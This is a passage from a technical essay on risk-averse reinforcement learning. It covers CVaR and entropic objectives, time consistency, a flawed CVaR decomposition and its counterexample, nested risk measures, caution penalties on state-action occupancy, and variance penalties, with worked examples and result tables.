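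Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their fixes may not stabilise every setting and that β needs tuning for each task. Their update also discounts the next state's value to keep long runs stable, but it holds β fixed. Working through the algebra shows that the resulting measure applies the same risk aversion afresh at every step. It is therefore not the entropic measure of the discounted return, which would require β to shrink from one step to the next.

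### CVaR with a moving target

For CVaR, the agent can carry out its original plan if it remembers one extra number. The formula from the previous section, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, is

CVaR(X) = max over z of { z − E[(z − X)⁺]/α }

Think of z as a target. The agent pays for every unit by which the return falls short of z and gains nothing for exceeding it. The agent also maximises over policies, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter, so it can fix z first and then look for the policy with the smallest expected shortfall. Expected shortfall is an ordinary average, and it has a Bellman equation as long as the state includes how much of the target is left:

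W(s, z) = min over a of E[ γ W(s′, (z − r)/γ) ]

At the end of a run, W is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. After each reward, the agent subtracts the reward from the target and divides by γ to express the remainder in the next step's units.

In the coin example, the best target for the gambling plan is 10. After a losing toss, the target is still 10. The sure 0 falls short of it by 10 and the gamble falls short by 6 on average, so the agent gambles as planned. An agent that recomputed its CVaR at this point would lower its target to 0 and refuse the gamble. After a winning toss, the target is −90, so a later choice would matter only if it risked losing more than 90.

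The extra variable is continuous and has no natural bounds, and Hau and colleagues note that people have considered the approach inefficient in practice for that reason. The agent also has to find z. For a fixed policy, the expression in braces is concave in z, so it has a single, possibly flat, peak. The maximum over policies can have several peaks. At the 40% level in the coin example, the best achievable value is 0 at z = 0, drops to −0.5 at z = 2 and rises to 2.5 at z = 10. A search that starts near z = 0 and only moves uphill will stop at the guaranteed return of 0.

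The same difficulty appears in terms of probabilities. CVaR is a maximum of averages, and each average is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so CVaR is convex in them. Maximising a convex function means comparing separate peaks. (It also means that tossing a coin between two plans never raises CVaR above the better one's.)

### The decomposition that let the agent answer the adversary

In 2015 Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone proposed that the agent keep track of its current risk level instead of a target. The risk level is a more convenient extra variable because it always lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to divide into a grid.

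The idea comes from the adversary behind CVaR at level α, which can multiply any probability by up to 1/α. The adversary can apply part of this factor at the first random step and the rest later. If it multiplies the probability of reaching some state by k, the risk level in that state becomes kα. In the coin example, the adversary doubles the probability of a losing toss, which raises the level from 0.5 to 1. CVaR at level 1 is the plain average, so the recursion correctly gives 4.

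This way of splitting CVaR over time is exact for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues used it to search for the best policy by maximising over actions at every state and risk level. Many later papers built on their algorithm, and it was used in motion planning for automated vehicles. In 2023, Hau and colleagues published a one-step counterexample to the claim that this search finds the best policy.

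The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and maximises CVaR at the 50% level. The second state always pays 10. In the first, it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. With the gamble, the worst half of outcomes consists of the −50s, which have overall probability 0.2, and enough of the 10s to make up the remaining 0.3, so CVaR is −14. With the sure 0, CVaR is 0, the best the agent can do.

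Suppose the adversary gives the first state a probability q instead of 0.5. After the adversary's remaining moves, the expected return is 10 − 10q if the agent takes the sure 0, and the larger of 10 − 60q and 90q − 50 if it gambles. The adversary picks q = 1 against the sure 0 and q = 0.4 against the gamble, which gives the correct values of 0 and −14. But the recursion maximises over actions separately for each q, so it lets the agent gamble when q is high and take the sure 0 when q is low. The adversary's best reply is then q = 0.6, and the recursion returns a value of 4, which no policy achieves.

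A real agent can't do this, because the adversary is only a way of calculating CVaR and never makes a move the agent could observe. The 2015 proof wrongly assumed that the order of the maximum over actions and the minimum over q didn't matter. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. At q = 0.6 the two actions tie, so the algorithm may return the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

Hau and colleagues found that a similar recursion fails for entropic value at risk, the worst average within a fixed KL divergence of the model, even when the policy is fixed. The method works for ordinary value at risk because both operations are maximisations. Methods that track the accumulated reward aren't affected.

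Godbout and Durand (2025) explain this failure in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. Calculating the CVaR of a policy means choosing the worst reweighting of complete histories. The recursion instead chooses reweightings one state at a time, and each choice changes the risk level, which can change the policy's next action. The two calculations agree only if the assigned risk levels satisfy a set of consistency conditions. For some policies these conditions contradict each other, and the recursion then overestimates the policy's CVaR. In the example above, the overestimate is 4 if the tie is broken in favor of the sure 0 and 18 if it is broken in favor of the gamble.

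Godbout and Durand also show that even a repaired algorithm could not always produce the single policy people had hoped to train, one that takes the risk level as an input and is optimal for every starting level. They construct a decision process in which no such policy exists, and they recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

### Learning the tail of the return

The target method extends to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the return's quantiles, with at least as much weight on worse quantiles as on better ones. These include CVaR and any mixture of CVaR with the mean. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* presents a deep learning algorithm for this family. The algorithm adds the reward collected so far and the current discount to the state, and its critic learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the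 average. It alternates between using the learned distribution to compute a concave function of the return, which replaces the target z, and training the actor to maximise the average of that function.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the objective never gets worse and the updates converge, but they may not converge to the best policy. In the coin example at the 40% level, an agent that starts with the sure 0 computes a target of 0. The sure 0 is the best choice for that target, so the agent never finds the gamble.

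The experiments cover simulated robots with random penalties for speed or for leaning too far, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent sets the doses of two drugs over 1,000 days. The next table compares the base algorithm with and without risk aversion. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 100 matches an expert one. The tail is the worst 10% of runs for HIV and the worst 20% for the robots. Each number is an average over five training runs.

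| Task | Training data | Risk-neutral: mean / tail | Risk-averse: mean / tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Live interaction | 82.2 / 76.4 | 97.7 / 93.3 |
| Walker2D | Live interaction | 82.3 / 67.0 | 97.2 / 93.6 |
| Hopper | Live interaction | 100.1 / 95.3 | 101.2 / 99.1 |
| HIV treatment | Fixed dataset | 71.8 / 37.3 | 76.0 / 43.7 |
| Walker2D | Fixed dataset | 86.3 / 69.8 | 88.7 / 81.9 |
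| HalfCheetah | Fixed dataset | 52.8 / 43.2 | 52.8 / 38.6 |
| Hopper | Fixed dataset | 68.3 / 56.6 | 54.2 / 43.4 |

With live interaction, the tail improves on every robot. The mean improves too, which caution can't explain, because an optimal risk-neutral agent would have the highest possible mean. Some of the gain must come from easier training or from the extra state variables.

With fixed datasets the results are mixed, and on Hopper the risk-averse agent does clearly worse in the lower tail of returns, which it was meant to improve. According to the paper, the critic estimates the lowest quantiles poorly because few samples fall there, and a risk-averse objective gives these quantiles the most weight.

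A portfolio experiment in the same paper was similarly noisy. The agent divided money between US shares, gold and cash, using prices from 2005 to 2024 with the last fifth held back for testing. Optimising CVaR alone raised the tail score in the test period from 0.8 to 33.2, but the standard deviation across training runs was 40.6. With a weight of 20% on the mean, the tail score was 30.7 and the standard deviation 15.9.

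Many earlier deep learning methods omit the extra state variables. At each state, they learn the distribution of the remaining return and choose the action that scores best on a risk measure such as CVaR. Like the agent that recomputes after the coin toss, they in general optimise neither the risk of the whole run nor any consistent alternative. In the robot tests, adding this kind of risk aversion to one algorithm lowered the tail score from 52.9 to 46.6 on Hopper and from 31.0 to 27.3 on Walker2D, although scores varied widely between training runs.

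### Applying risk at every step

Another approach gives up on scoring the whole run. A nested risk measure replaces the average in Bellman's equation with a certainty equivalent, which I write CE:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ CE[V(s′)] }

The value of the next state already includes the risk of everything after it, so the risk measure is nested, with each step's measure applied to the result of the next. Plans never reverse, and an optimal policy needs only the current state. Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a theorem showing that any time-consistent measure must have this nested form if it is monotone, gives zero risk to zero cost, and lets known costs pass through unchanged.

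The resulting number is harder to interpret for a whole run. Suppose that in each of 20 steps an agent loses 1 with probability 10%, independently and without discounting. The expected loss is 2, and the average loss in the worst tenth of runs is about 4.6. Nested CVaR at the 10% level counts only the worst tenth of outcomes at every step, so it gives a loss of 20, which happens once in 10²⁰ runs. To protect against the worst tenth of runs, a designer would have to choose a much milder level for each step, and the right level depends on the task and its length.

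*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) treats the two approaches as separate modelling choices. Measuring the risk of the whole run may let the agent enter a dangerous state as long as it does so in few runs. Nested measures discourage this at every step, which can be necessary for a safety-critical task or far too conservative.

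Their paper asks how much data nested measures require. It covers certainty equivalents of the form

CE(X) = max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }

where u is a concave utility function. This family includes CVaR, the entropic measure and monotone mean-variance. The agent can query a simulator for any state and action, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the question is how many queries guarantee a nearly optimal policy.

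For CVaR at level α, the number must grow at least as fast as 1/α², so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies the number by about 100. For the entropic measure, the upper bound contains the factor (exp(β/(1 − γ)) − 1)². With γ = 0.9, this factor is about 3 when β = 0.1 and about 485 million when β = 1. Earlier work proved a lower bound that is exponential in the horizon, so better analysis can't remove the exponential growth.

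No fixed number of queries is enough when the agent cares about the worst case. For example, an action might lead to a good state with certainty in one world, but with probability 0.999999 in another. The worst cases differ as much as possible, yet a thousand samples will almost always look identical in the two worlds. For any larger fixed number of samples, the bad outcome can be made rare enough that the same thing happens. The same construction works when the agent cares about the worst case of the whole run, so the difficulty doesn't come from nesting.

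### Estimating risk from two samples

Nested measures are also difficult to learn from samples. A single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of an average, but usually not of a risk measure, because a risk measure depends nonlinearly on the probabilities. Ruszczyński and Zhang avoid this problem by choosing a risk measure defined as the average value of the worst of N independently drawn next states. Because this is an average, one batch of N draws gives an unbiased estimate.

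Even N = 2 is enough to make the agent take the long route. On the sloping tile in the grid, the chance that at least one of two draws ends in the pit is 9.75%, so stepping right from P has a value of 0.9025 × 20 − 0.0975 × 50 ≈ 13.2 instead of 16.5. This lowers the value of the short route to 10.86, below the long route's 11.87. The measure is coherent, and larger batches bring it closer to the worst case.

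Ruszczyński and Zhang combine this with a linear approximation of the value function for problems with too many states to list. They bound the regret, which is how much worse the agent does in total than the best policy while it learns. Over K episodes, the regret grows at most in proportion to √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. But the bound also contains a factor of Nᴴ⁻¹, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With N = 2, this factor is 128 for 8 steps and over 500,000 for 20.

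*Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (Patel and Ruszczyński, 2026) replaced the linear approximation with a neural network and tested the method on a simulated underwater robot. The robot visits collection points, picks up information of uncertain value and delivers it at transmission points. It has a fixed chance of being destroyed at every step, so carrying a large load for a long time is risky.

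A network that controlled every movement failed to learn a workable policy. A standard shortest-path algorithm therefore handled the route-finding, and the network was trained only to decide whether to head for the nearest collection point or the nearest transmission point. Ten summary features, such as the distance to each kind of point and the size of the load, replaced a full description of the map. The network with the full description fitted the training data better but did worse on new maps.

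After 8,000 training episodes, the policies were tested in 300 new environments. They also worked on problem sizes that hadn't occurred in training. With N = 2, the robot's costs rose above their average by less than they did with risk-neutral training. When the training simulator was wrong about the environment, the average cost was also lower, which is consistent with the adversarial view of risk.

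The trained objective only approximates the nested measure, for two reasons that Patel and Ruszczyński point out. During training, they represented the chance of destruction by discounting future costs more heavily, which is exact for averages but not for risk measures. Each of the network's decisions also covers many steps of movement, while a nested measure should apply risk at every step. Partly because of the first approximation, they tested the policies with destruction simulated explicitly.

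## Caution as a penalty on where the agent spends its time

Measuring the risk of the total return breaks Bellman's recursion, and each repair has a drawback. In 2020 Junyu Zhang, Amrit Singh Bedi, Mengdi Wang and Alec Koppel instead proposed a penalty on the occupancy measure, which they called caution. If the penalty is convex in the occupancy, the problem stays tractable. They published the journal version in June 2021.

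### Reinforcement learning as a flow problem

Suppose a function v satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

for every state and action. Then v is at least as large as the optimal value in every state, and the smallest such function is the optimal value itself. Finding it is a linear program: minimise Σ ξ(s) v(s) subject to these inequalities, where ξ(s) is the probability of starting in s.

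Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. When a solution exists, both have the same optimal value. Here each constraint belongs to a state-action pair, and the dual variables are the occupancies, up to a factor of 1 − γ:

maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)
subject to d(s, a) ≥ 0 and
Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) ξ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) d(s′, a′) for every s

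The equation balances the flow through each state. Time in s comes from runs that start there or moves that arrive there. On the short route past the pit, S has occupancy 0.1 because every run starts there, and P has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 because every run then moves to P.

Any d that satisfies these constraints is the occupancy of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a)/Σ d(s, ·). Zhang, Bedi and colleagues prove this in *Beyond Cumulative Returns via Reinforcement Learning over State-Action Occupancy Measures*. They multiply the flow equation for s by the probability of action a, which gives d(s, a) as a starting term plus γ times the arrivals from one step earlier. Repeatedly substituting this equation into itself gives the starting distribution, plus γ times the distribution after one step, plus γ² times the distribution after two steps, and so on, which is the definition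 of occupancy. An optimiser can therefore search over occupancies and compute the policy at the end.

The cautious version keeps the constraints and changes the objective to

maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − cρ(d)

where ρ is the penalty and c its weight. A curved penalty can move the best point away from the corners of the set of occupancies, where the deterministic policies are, and the policy then has to randomise.

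Zhang and colleagues write that their approach avoids the computational challenges of time inconsistency. Their computation does avoid them because it never uses Bellman's equation, but the agent's preferences can still reverse. Suppose a rule limits time in the pit to 4.2%. When the agent plans from S, the short route is allowed because it would spend 0.81 × 5% = 4.05% of its time in the pit. If the agent solves the problem again on reaching P, it is one step closer to the fall, so the share rises to 4.5% and the same move is forbidden.

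### What the penalty can express

The first example in the 2020 paper is a log barrier, which keeps the agent inside a safe set for more than a fraction 1 − δ of its time:

ρ(d) = −log(d(safe) − (1 − δ))

The penalty grows without limit as the safe share falls towards 1 − δ. If everything except the pit is safe and δ is 5%, the penalty is 3.00 for the long route and 4.66 for the short one. With c = 0.1, the best policy goes right at S about 73% of the time.

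A similar barrier can require a minimum expected return on each of several tasks. With any positive weight c, the optimal policy meets all the requirements, provided that some policy meets them with room to spare, because the penalty is infinite for every policy that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues state this result for c large enough, but the size of c only determines how much margin the agent keeps.

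Their second example, peak risk, is the share of time the agent spends in whichever danger zone it visits most. Suppose tile B holds the bed of seedlings, so the grid has two danger zones. An agent on the short route spends 4.05% of its time in the pit and none on the seedlings, while an agent on the long route spends 8.1% on the seedlings and none in the pit. An agent that goes right with probability 2/3 spends 2.7% in each, which is the lowest possible peak risk. For any c above about 4.9, this mixture is the best policy, and no deterministic policy matches it.

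The penalty can also be the KL divergence, or another convex distance, from a reference occupancy learned from demonstrations. If the demonstrations record the states visited but not the actions taken, the penalty can compare only states.

The last example is the variance of the reward at a randomly chosen moment, which is Σ d r² − (Σ d r)² when the rewards are deterministic. This differs from the variance of the return. The long route has a return variance of zero, but its per-step variance is about 28 because most steps earn −1 or 0 and one earns 20. The short route's per-step variance is about 44. Unlike the other examples, this penalty isn't convex in the occupancy.

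### Two meanings of "convex"

An agent with one state might have two actions, one that always earns 0 and one that always earns 1. The variance of its per-step reward is 0 if it always takes the same action and 0.25 if it takes each action half the time. Its KL divergence from a reference policy that uses both actions equally is log 2 ≈ 0.69 in the first case and 0 in the second. As the agent shifts from always taking one action to always taking the other, variance rises and then falls because it is concave in the distribution, while KL divergence falls and then rises because it is convex.

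Yet variance is convex in the outcomes. If the agent could receive half of each action's reward instead of tossing a coin between the two actions, it would earn 0.5 every time, with no variance. Averaging outcomes is diversification, whereas a coin toss adds uncertainty about which distribution the agent will get.

| Quantity | Curvature in the outcomes | Curvature in the distribution |
|---|---|---|
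| Expected cost | Linear | Linear |
| KL to a reference | Does not depend on them | Convex |
| Entropic risk | Convex | Concave |
| CVaR (as the risk −CVaR) | Convex | Concave |
| Variance | Convex | Concave |
| Failure probability | Neither | Linear |
| Value at risk | Neither | Neither |

The entropic measure is concave in the probabilities because it is the logarithm of an average, the average is linear in the probabilities, and the logarithm is concave. Variance is also concave because it is an average minus the square of another average. The risk −CVaR is concave because CVaR is convex in the probabilities. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that value at risk, by contrast, isn't concave in the distribution.

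*Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) correctly describes the entropic measure as convex, meaning convex in the outcomes. That doesn't make it suitable for a convex method over occupancies. The entropic risk and CVaR of the return are not caution penalties, because the occupancy doesn't determine the distribution of the return. Both become functions of the occupancy when applied to the reward at a random moment, but they are then concave in the occupancy.

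If failure means entering a particular state, the discounted probability of failure is linear in the occupancy. Penalising that probability is the same as adding a negative reward for entering the state, so a larger penalty for the pit would have the same effect.

If a risk measure is concave in the distribution, an agent that minimises it never gains by randomising, as with CVaR. Shapiro and Li mention this use of concavity in proving that optimal non-randomised policies exist. Concavity also makes the measure sensitive to rare outcomes. If a coherent risk measure that is concave in the distribution gives a risk of 10, adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million raises it to at least 1,010. The same change usually barely affects value at risk. Shapiro and Li call this sensitivity a lack of statistical robustness, but they note that some authors see it as an advantage because the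 measure accounts for large losses. Designers often want this sensitivity in a safety penalty, although it also means that one bad data point can dominate the estimate.

### Why the curvature matters for the search

Let F(d) be the reward minus the penalty, and let d* be the best occupancy. If the penalty is convex, F is concave. Moving a small fraction ε of the way from d to d* then gives

F((1 − ε)d + εd*) ≥ F(d) + ε(F(d*) − F(d))

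Every mixture of two occupancies is the occupancy of some policy, so this move is always available. An agent that isn't at the optimum can therefore always improve by a small step, and a local search can't get stuck at a false optimum.

With a variance penalty, the agent can get stuck at a poor local optimum. In the two-action example, let p be the share of time on the action that earns 1. The objective is p − cp(1 − p). If c is greater than 1, its slope at p = 0 is negative, so an agent that starts near 0 moves to 0 and stays there. It then earns nothing, although p = 1 would earn 1 at every step, also with no variance. With the KL penalty and c = 1, the only optimum is p ≈ 0.73, and the agent reaches it from any starting point.

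The problem is usually not concave in the policy's probabilities. For example, if the agent must take two actions in a row to reach a goal, and the policy chooses them with probabilities p and q, the agent reaches the goal with probability pq, which is neither convex nor concave in p and q together. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term hidden convexity for a problem that becomes convex after an invertible change of variables. Here the change is from policies to occupancies, and it is invertible on the states the agent can reach.

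Convexity also makes duality hold. Suppose the optimiser may violate the flow equations, but each state s has a multiplier v(s), and the objective is adjusted by v(s) times the imbalance at s. When F is concave, some choice of multipliers removes any gain from violating the equations, so the best solution to this relaxed problem has a value no higher than the best feasible one. With a nonconvex penalty, such multipliers may not exist. The right multipliers are the optimal state values when there is no penalty, but generally not when there is one, because the penalty changes how much a visit to a state contributes to the objective.

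### The algorithm and its data requirements

The algorithm in the 2020 paper adjusts occupancies and Lagrange multipliers together. It isn't given the transition probabilities, but it can query a simulator about any state and action.

1. Give every state-action pair the same occupancy, and choose any starting prices.
2. Draw a pair (s, a) from the current occupancies, mixed with a little of the uniform distribution so that every pair has some chance. Draw a starting state as well.
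3. Ask the simulator for a reward r and a next state s′.
4. Raise the price of s, and lower the prices of s′ and of the starting state. A state whose occupancy exceeds its arrivals becomes more expensive on average. Cut off any price that exceeds a fixed limit.
5. Score the drawn pair with r + γv(s′) − v(s), divided by its chance of being drawn. Then subtract c times the slope of the penalty from the score of every pair.
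6. Multiply each occupancy by the exponential of a small step size times its score, and rescale the results to the correct total.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6, average the occupancies over all rounds, and read off the policy.

The exponential in step 6 comes from a KL term that keeps each new occupancy close to the previous one. This term is part of the search method, whatever penalty the designer chooses. The algorithm also shifts the scores so that none is positive, which simplifies the proof. The shift is on average the same for every pair, and it cancels because the occupancies always have the same sum.

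With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples that guarantees an expected error of at most ε is proportional to

|S||A| log(|S||A|) (1 + 2cσ)² / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and σ bounds how fast the penalty changes with the occupancy of each state-action pair. Doubling the number of states slightly more than doubles the data needed, which matches the best dependence for ordinary reinforcement learning. Halving the error takes four times as much data. Caution multiplies the bound by (1 + 2cσ)², which is 9 when cσ = 1 and 121 when cσ = 5. The horizon can matter far more, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

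The guarantee applies to the averaged occupancy, which satisfies the flow equations only approximately, so the resulting policy has a slightly different true occupancy. Zhang and colleagues bound the violation by letting the multipliers on these equations reach twice the size the optimum could need, which always leaves room to penalize an imbalance. Combined with the limit on slopes, their bound implies that the policy loses at most another ε in expectation.

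KL violates the bounded-slope requirement because its slope is infinite where an occupancy is zero, so Zhang and colleagues impose a tiny minimum, such as 10⁻¹⁵, on both distributions. With γ = 0.9, this gives σ ≈ 3.6, and at c = 1 the factor is about 66. In return, the KL divergence between the algorithm's answer and the optimum is at most ε/c on average. The log barrier also has an unbounded slope, at the edge of the region it allows.

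The paper assumes that runs start in a uniformly random state and says this loses no generality. That is true for expected return, because one policy can be optimal from every state, but not for a curved penalty, which depends on the whole occupancy and therefore on where runs begin. A designer who knows that the robot always starts at S should solve the problem for that starting state.

The method is also limited in practice because it needs a simulator that can be set to any state and stores a number for every state-action pair. The paper's tests use a grid of 100 cells, but a state made up of 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible values.

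### Larger problems

For larger problems, an agent's policy usually has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, which the agent improves by gradient ascent. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) proves that this still works under certain conditions when the objective is a concave function of the occupancy. The main condition is that parameters and occupancies correspond one to one, smoothly in both directions. A table of action probabilities meets the conditions if every state has some chance of being the starting state. The error then shrinks at least in proportion to 1/t after t steps. It shrinks exponentially fast if the objective is strongly concave, as with a KL penalty, so a penalty can make learning easier. The proof doesn't cover neural networks in general, because many settings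 of the weights can produce the same policy.

One experiment tested a log barrier penalty on Frozen Lake, a small grid of ice and holes, with added obstacles that carried a cost. With no penalty, the agent earned the most reward and hit obstacles most often. With a penalty weight of 4, the largest tested, the agent had the lowest cost and the lowest reward.

The variational method has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each gradient. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) derives a simpler rule: calculate the slope of the objective at the current occupancy, treat it as the reward, and take an ordinary policy gradient step. With a KL penalty and a reference occupancy q, the temporary reward is

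r(s, a) − c(1 + log(d(s, a)/q(s, a)))

The agent loses reward in places it visits more than the reference does and gains it in places it visits less. This temporary reward has to be recalculated as the agent's behaviour changes.

This rule requires an estimate of the occupancy. The 2023 paper argues that this is no harder than estimating action values, and it proposes updating each state's occupancy from that of the next state. But that is the wrong direction, because a state's occupancy depends on the states that lead into it. In the grid, where every run starts at S and never returns, the update would assign zero occupancy to every other tile. Counting visits works, but only when the number of states is small enough.

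Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, call the need to estimate every pair separately a major limitation of earlier work. They instead approximate the occupancy as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions, fitted by linear regression. In the tabular setting with a concave objective, their main algorithm needs about 1/ε² samples to get within ε of the best policy. With basis functions, it needs about 1/ε⁴ samples and is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is small, with a remaining error that depends on how well the basis functions fit. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the analysis to an unknown transition model and includes the errors from estimating the temporary rewards and from fitting values to earlier trajectories.

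Another approach, from *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, turns the problem into a game in which a second player sets the rewards. The second player chooses a plane that touches the convex penalty from below, the same kind of plane used to derive the adversary for a convex risk measure. The plane's slope for each state-action pair is subtracted from the reward for visiting that pair. The agent then has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which any standard algorithm can solve.

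The grid with two danger zones shows how the game works. Let c = 10, and in each round let the second player put the penalty on the zone with the greater average exposure so far. The agent goes right in the first round, so the pit has the greater exposure. The second player then penalizes the pit, and the agent goes up. Now the seedlings have the greater exposure, so the agent goes right again. If ties count against the pit, the agent then repeats a cycle of going up once and right twice. Its average behaviour approaches the mixture that goes right with probability 2/3, although its policy is deterministic in every round.

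The average is needed because no fixed reward reliably produces this mixture. The second player can at most make the two routes equally good, and then the agent has no reason to choose 2/3 over any other probability. With suitable algorithms for both players, the error after K rounds shrinks as 1/√K. If the agent must learn each round's answer from samples, the paper's bounds on the total data grow as 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴, depending on the second player's algorithm.

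*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses the same reduction in its theory of assigning storage containers in warehouses. Even when an objective is a concave function of the occupancy, the learner solves a single problem with a linear reward in each round.

### The average run and the actual run

The occupancy averages over runs, so the short route satisfies a log barrier that limits time in the pit to 5%. It spends an average of 4.05% of its discounted time in the pit, but one run in twenty spends 81% there.

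Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the whole approach because a trading strategy or medical treatment may run only once, and then the penalty on that run is what matters. If D is the occupancy of a single run, a caution penalty is ρ(E[D]), whereas the average penalty per run is E[ρ(D)]. For a convex ρ, Jensen's inequality gives ρ(E[D]) ≤ E[ρ(D)], so the caution penalty can understate the average penalty per run but never overstate it.

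The caution penalty can also favour the wrong policy, because it averages exposure over runs. The mixture that minimised peak exposure in the grid had a penalty of 0.027. It takes the short route in two thirds of runs and the long route in the rest. A run on the long route spends 0.081 of its time on the seedlings, and a run on the short route spends an average of 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.0405 in the pit. The mixture's average peak per run is therefore (2/3) × 0.0405 + (1/3) × 0.081 = 0.054, twice its penalty. Always taking the short route gives 0.0405 by either calculation, so the mixture has the lower penalty even though its average peak per run is higher.

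The right calculation depends on the harm. If many robots cross a lawn by two paths, and grass dies only under heavy traffic, spreading them out protects the lawn, so the average matters. If each run involves a different patient, one patient can be harmed even when average exposure is low, so each run must be assessed separately. The two calculations agree for linear objectives, so the choice between them doesn't affect expected return, failure probability or limits on expected cost.

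Mutti and colleagues bound how much an agent can lose by optimising the average when it will be judged on n runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ)/n)

where T is the number of steps in a run, S is the number of states and L limits how quickly the objective can change with the distribution of states. The loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The bound is loose, however. With L = 1, 10 steps, 10 states and δ = 5%, it is about 460/√n, while the loss can't exceed 2 in any case. It says nothing until n reaches about 53,000, and an upper bound can't show that the loss is ever large.

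The examples from Mutti and colleagues do show real losses. In one, the agent has 12 steps to match an expert that spends a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. The best policy for a single run matches the expert exactly every time, because the agent remembers how it has divided its time so far and can correct the balance. The policy that is optimal on average fails to match the expert in some runs. If an agent without memory could choose its state independently at each step with the right probabilities, only 24% of runs would have exactly four steps in one state and eight in the other. Mutti and colleagues also found losses in a task that rewards visiting all states evenly and in one that uses CVaR.

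Optimising for a single run is much harder. Mutti and colleagues convert the problem into an ordinary decision process by treating the whole history as the state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. With 10 states and 20 steps, there are at least 10²⁰ histories. They also show that an agent can learn a policy for this problem from a reasonable amount of data, but only if it is given a solver for the planning problem.

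They suggested that the difference fades when runs are infinitely long. That can happen if a long run keeps returning to the same states, so that one run comes to resemble the average. It doesn't happen in the pit, which the agent never leaves, or under discounting, which gives the first steps most of the weight however long the run is. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argued that the difference persists over infinite horizons.

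In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) respond with a method for the discounted case. They first prove that memory can still be necessary. In some problems, a policy that changes over time beats every fixed policy, and a policy that uses the history beats both. Their agent tracks its current state and the occupancy it has accumulated in this run, which is enough to calculate the final penalty. Ignoring everything after H steps worsens the objective by at most 8Lγᴴ, or about 0.04 for L = 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 50.

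At each step, the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search instead of computing a complete policy in advance. The search simulates possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. With enough simulations, it is guaranteed to find the best action. Santos and colleagues report better results than the baselines at exploring evenly, imitating behavior, and performing well under the worst of several cost functions. The method needs discrete states and actions, a model to simulate, and time to search before every move.

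## Variance and other nonconvex penalties

Variance is the only caution penalty in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues that isn't convex in the occupancy. It is also the oldest measure of risk in the field, and researchers still use it widely. The word refers to two different quantities, which can rank the same policies in opposite orders and differ greatly in how hard they are to optimise.

### Variance of the return and variance of the reward

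The return variance measures how much the total reward varies between runs, while the per-step variance measures how much the reward at a single step varies across all runs and steps. Only the per-step variance is a function of the occupancy.

Suppose a run has two steps and no discounting, and the agent can choose between two plans.

| Plan | Rewards | Mean return | Return variance | Per-step variance |
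|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 0, then 10, every time | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Coin toss | 4 and 4, or 6 and 6 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

An agent that penalises return variance picks the late payment, and one that penalises per-step variance picks the coin toss.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, describe how some methods use the per-step variance as a proxy for the return variance. The justification is the bound

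Var(X) ≤ Var(r)/(1 − γ)²

A low per-step variance therefore guarantees a low return variance, but the return variance can also be low when the per-step variance is high. For example, the long route around the pit has a true return variance of zero, although the bound is about 2,800.

Luo and colleagues use a maze where each move costs 1 to show how penalizing per-step reward variance can discourage an agent from reaching the goal. The short path crosses a cell with a random reward of −15, −1 or 13, which also averages −1. The safe path has no randomness, so its return variance is zero regardless of the goal reward. But when the goal reward rises from 10 to 20, the safe path's per-step variance rises from 10 to 36.4. With a weight of 0.1 on that variance, the safe path scores 0.91 − 3.64 = −2.73 per step. Walking in circles forever has zero per-step variance and scores −1, so the penalized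 objective ranks it above taking the safe path to the goal.

### Why return variance is hard to optimise

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that deciding whether some policy reaches a given mean return while keeping the return variance below a given limit is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

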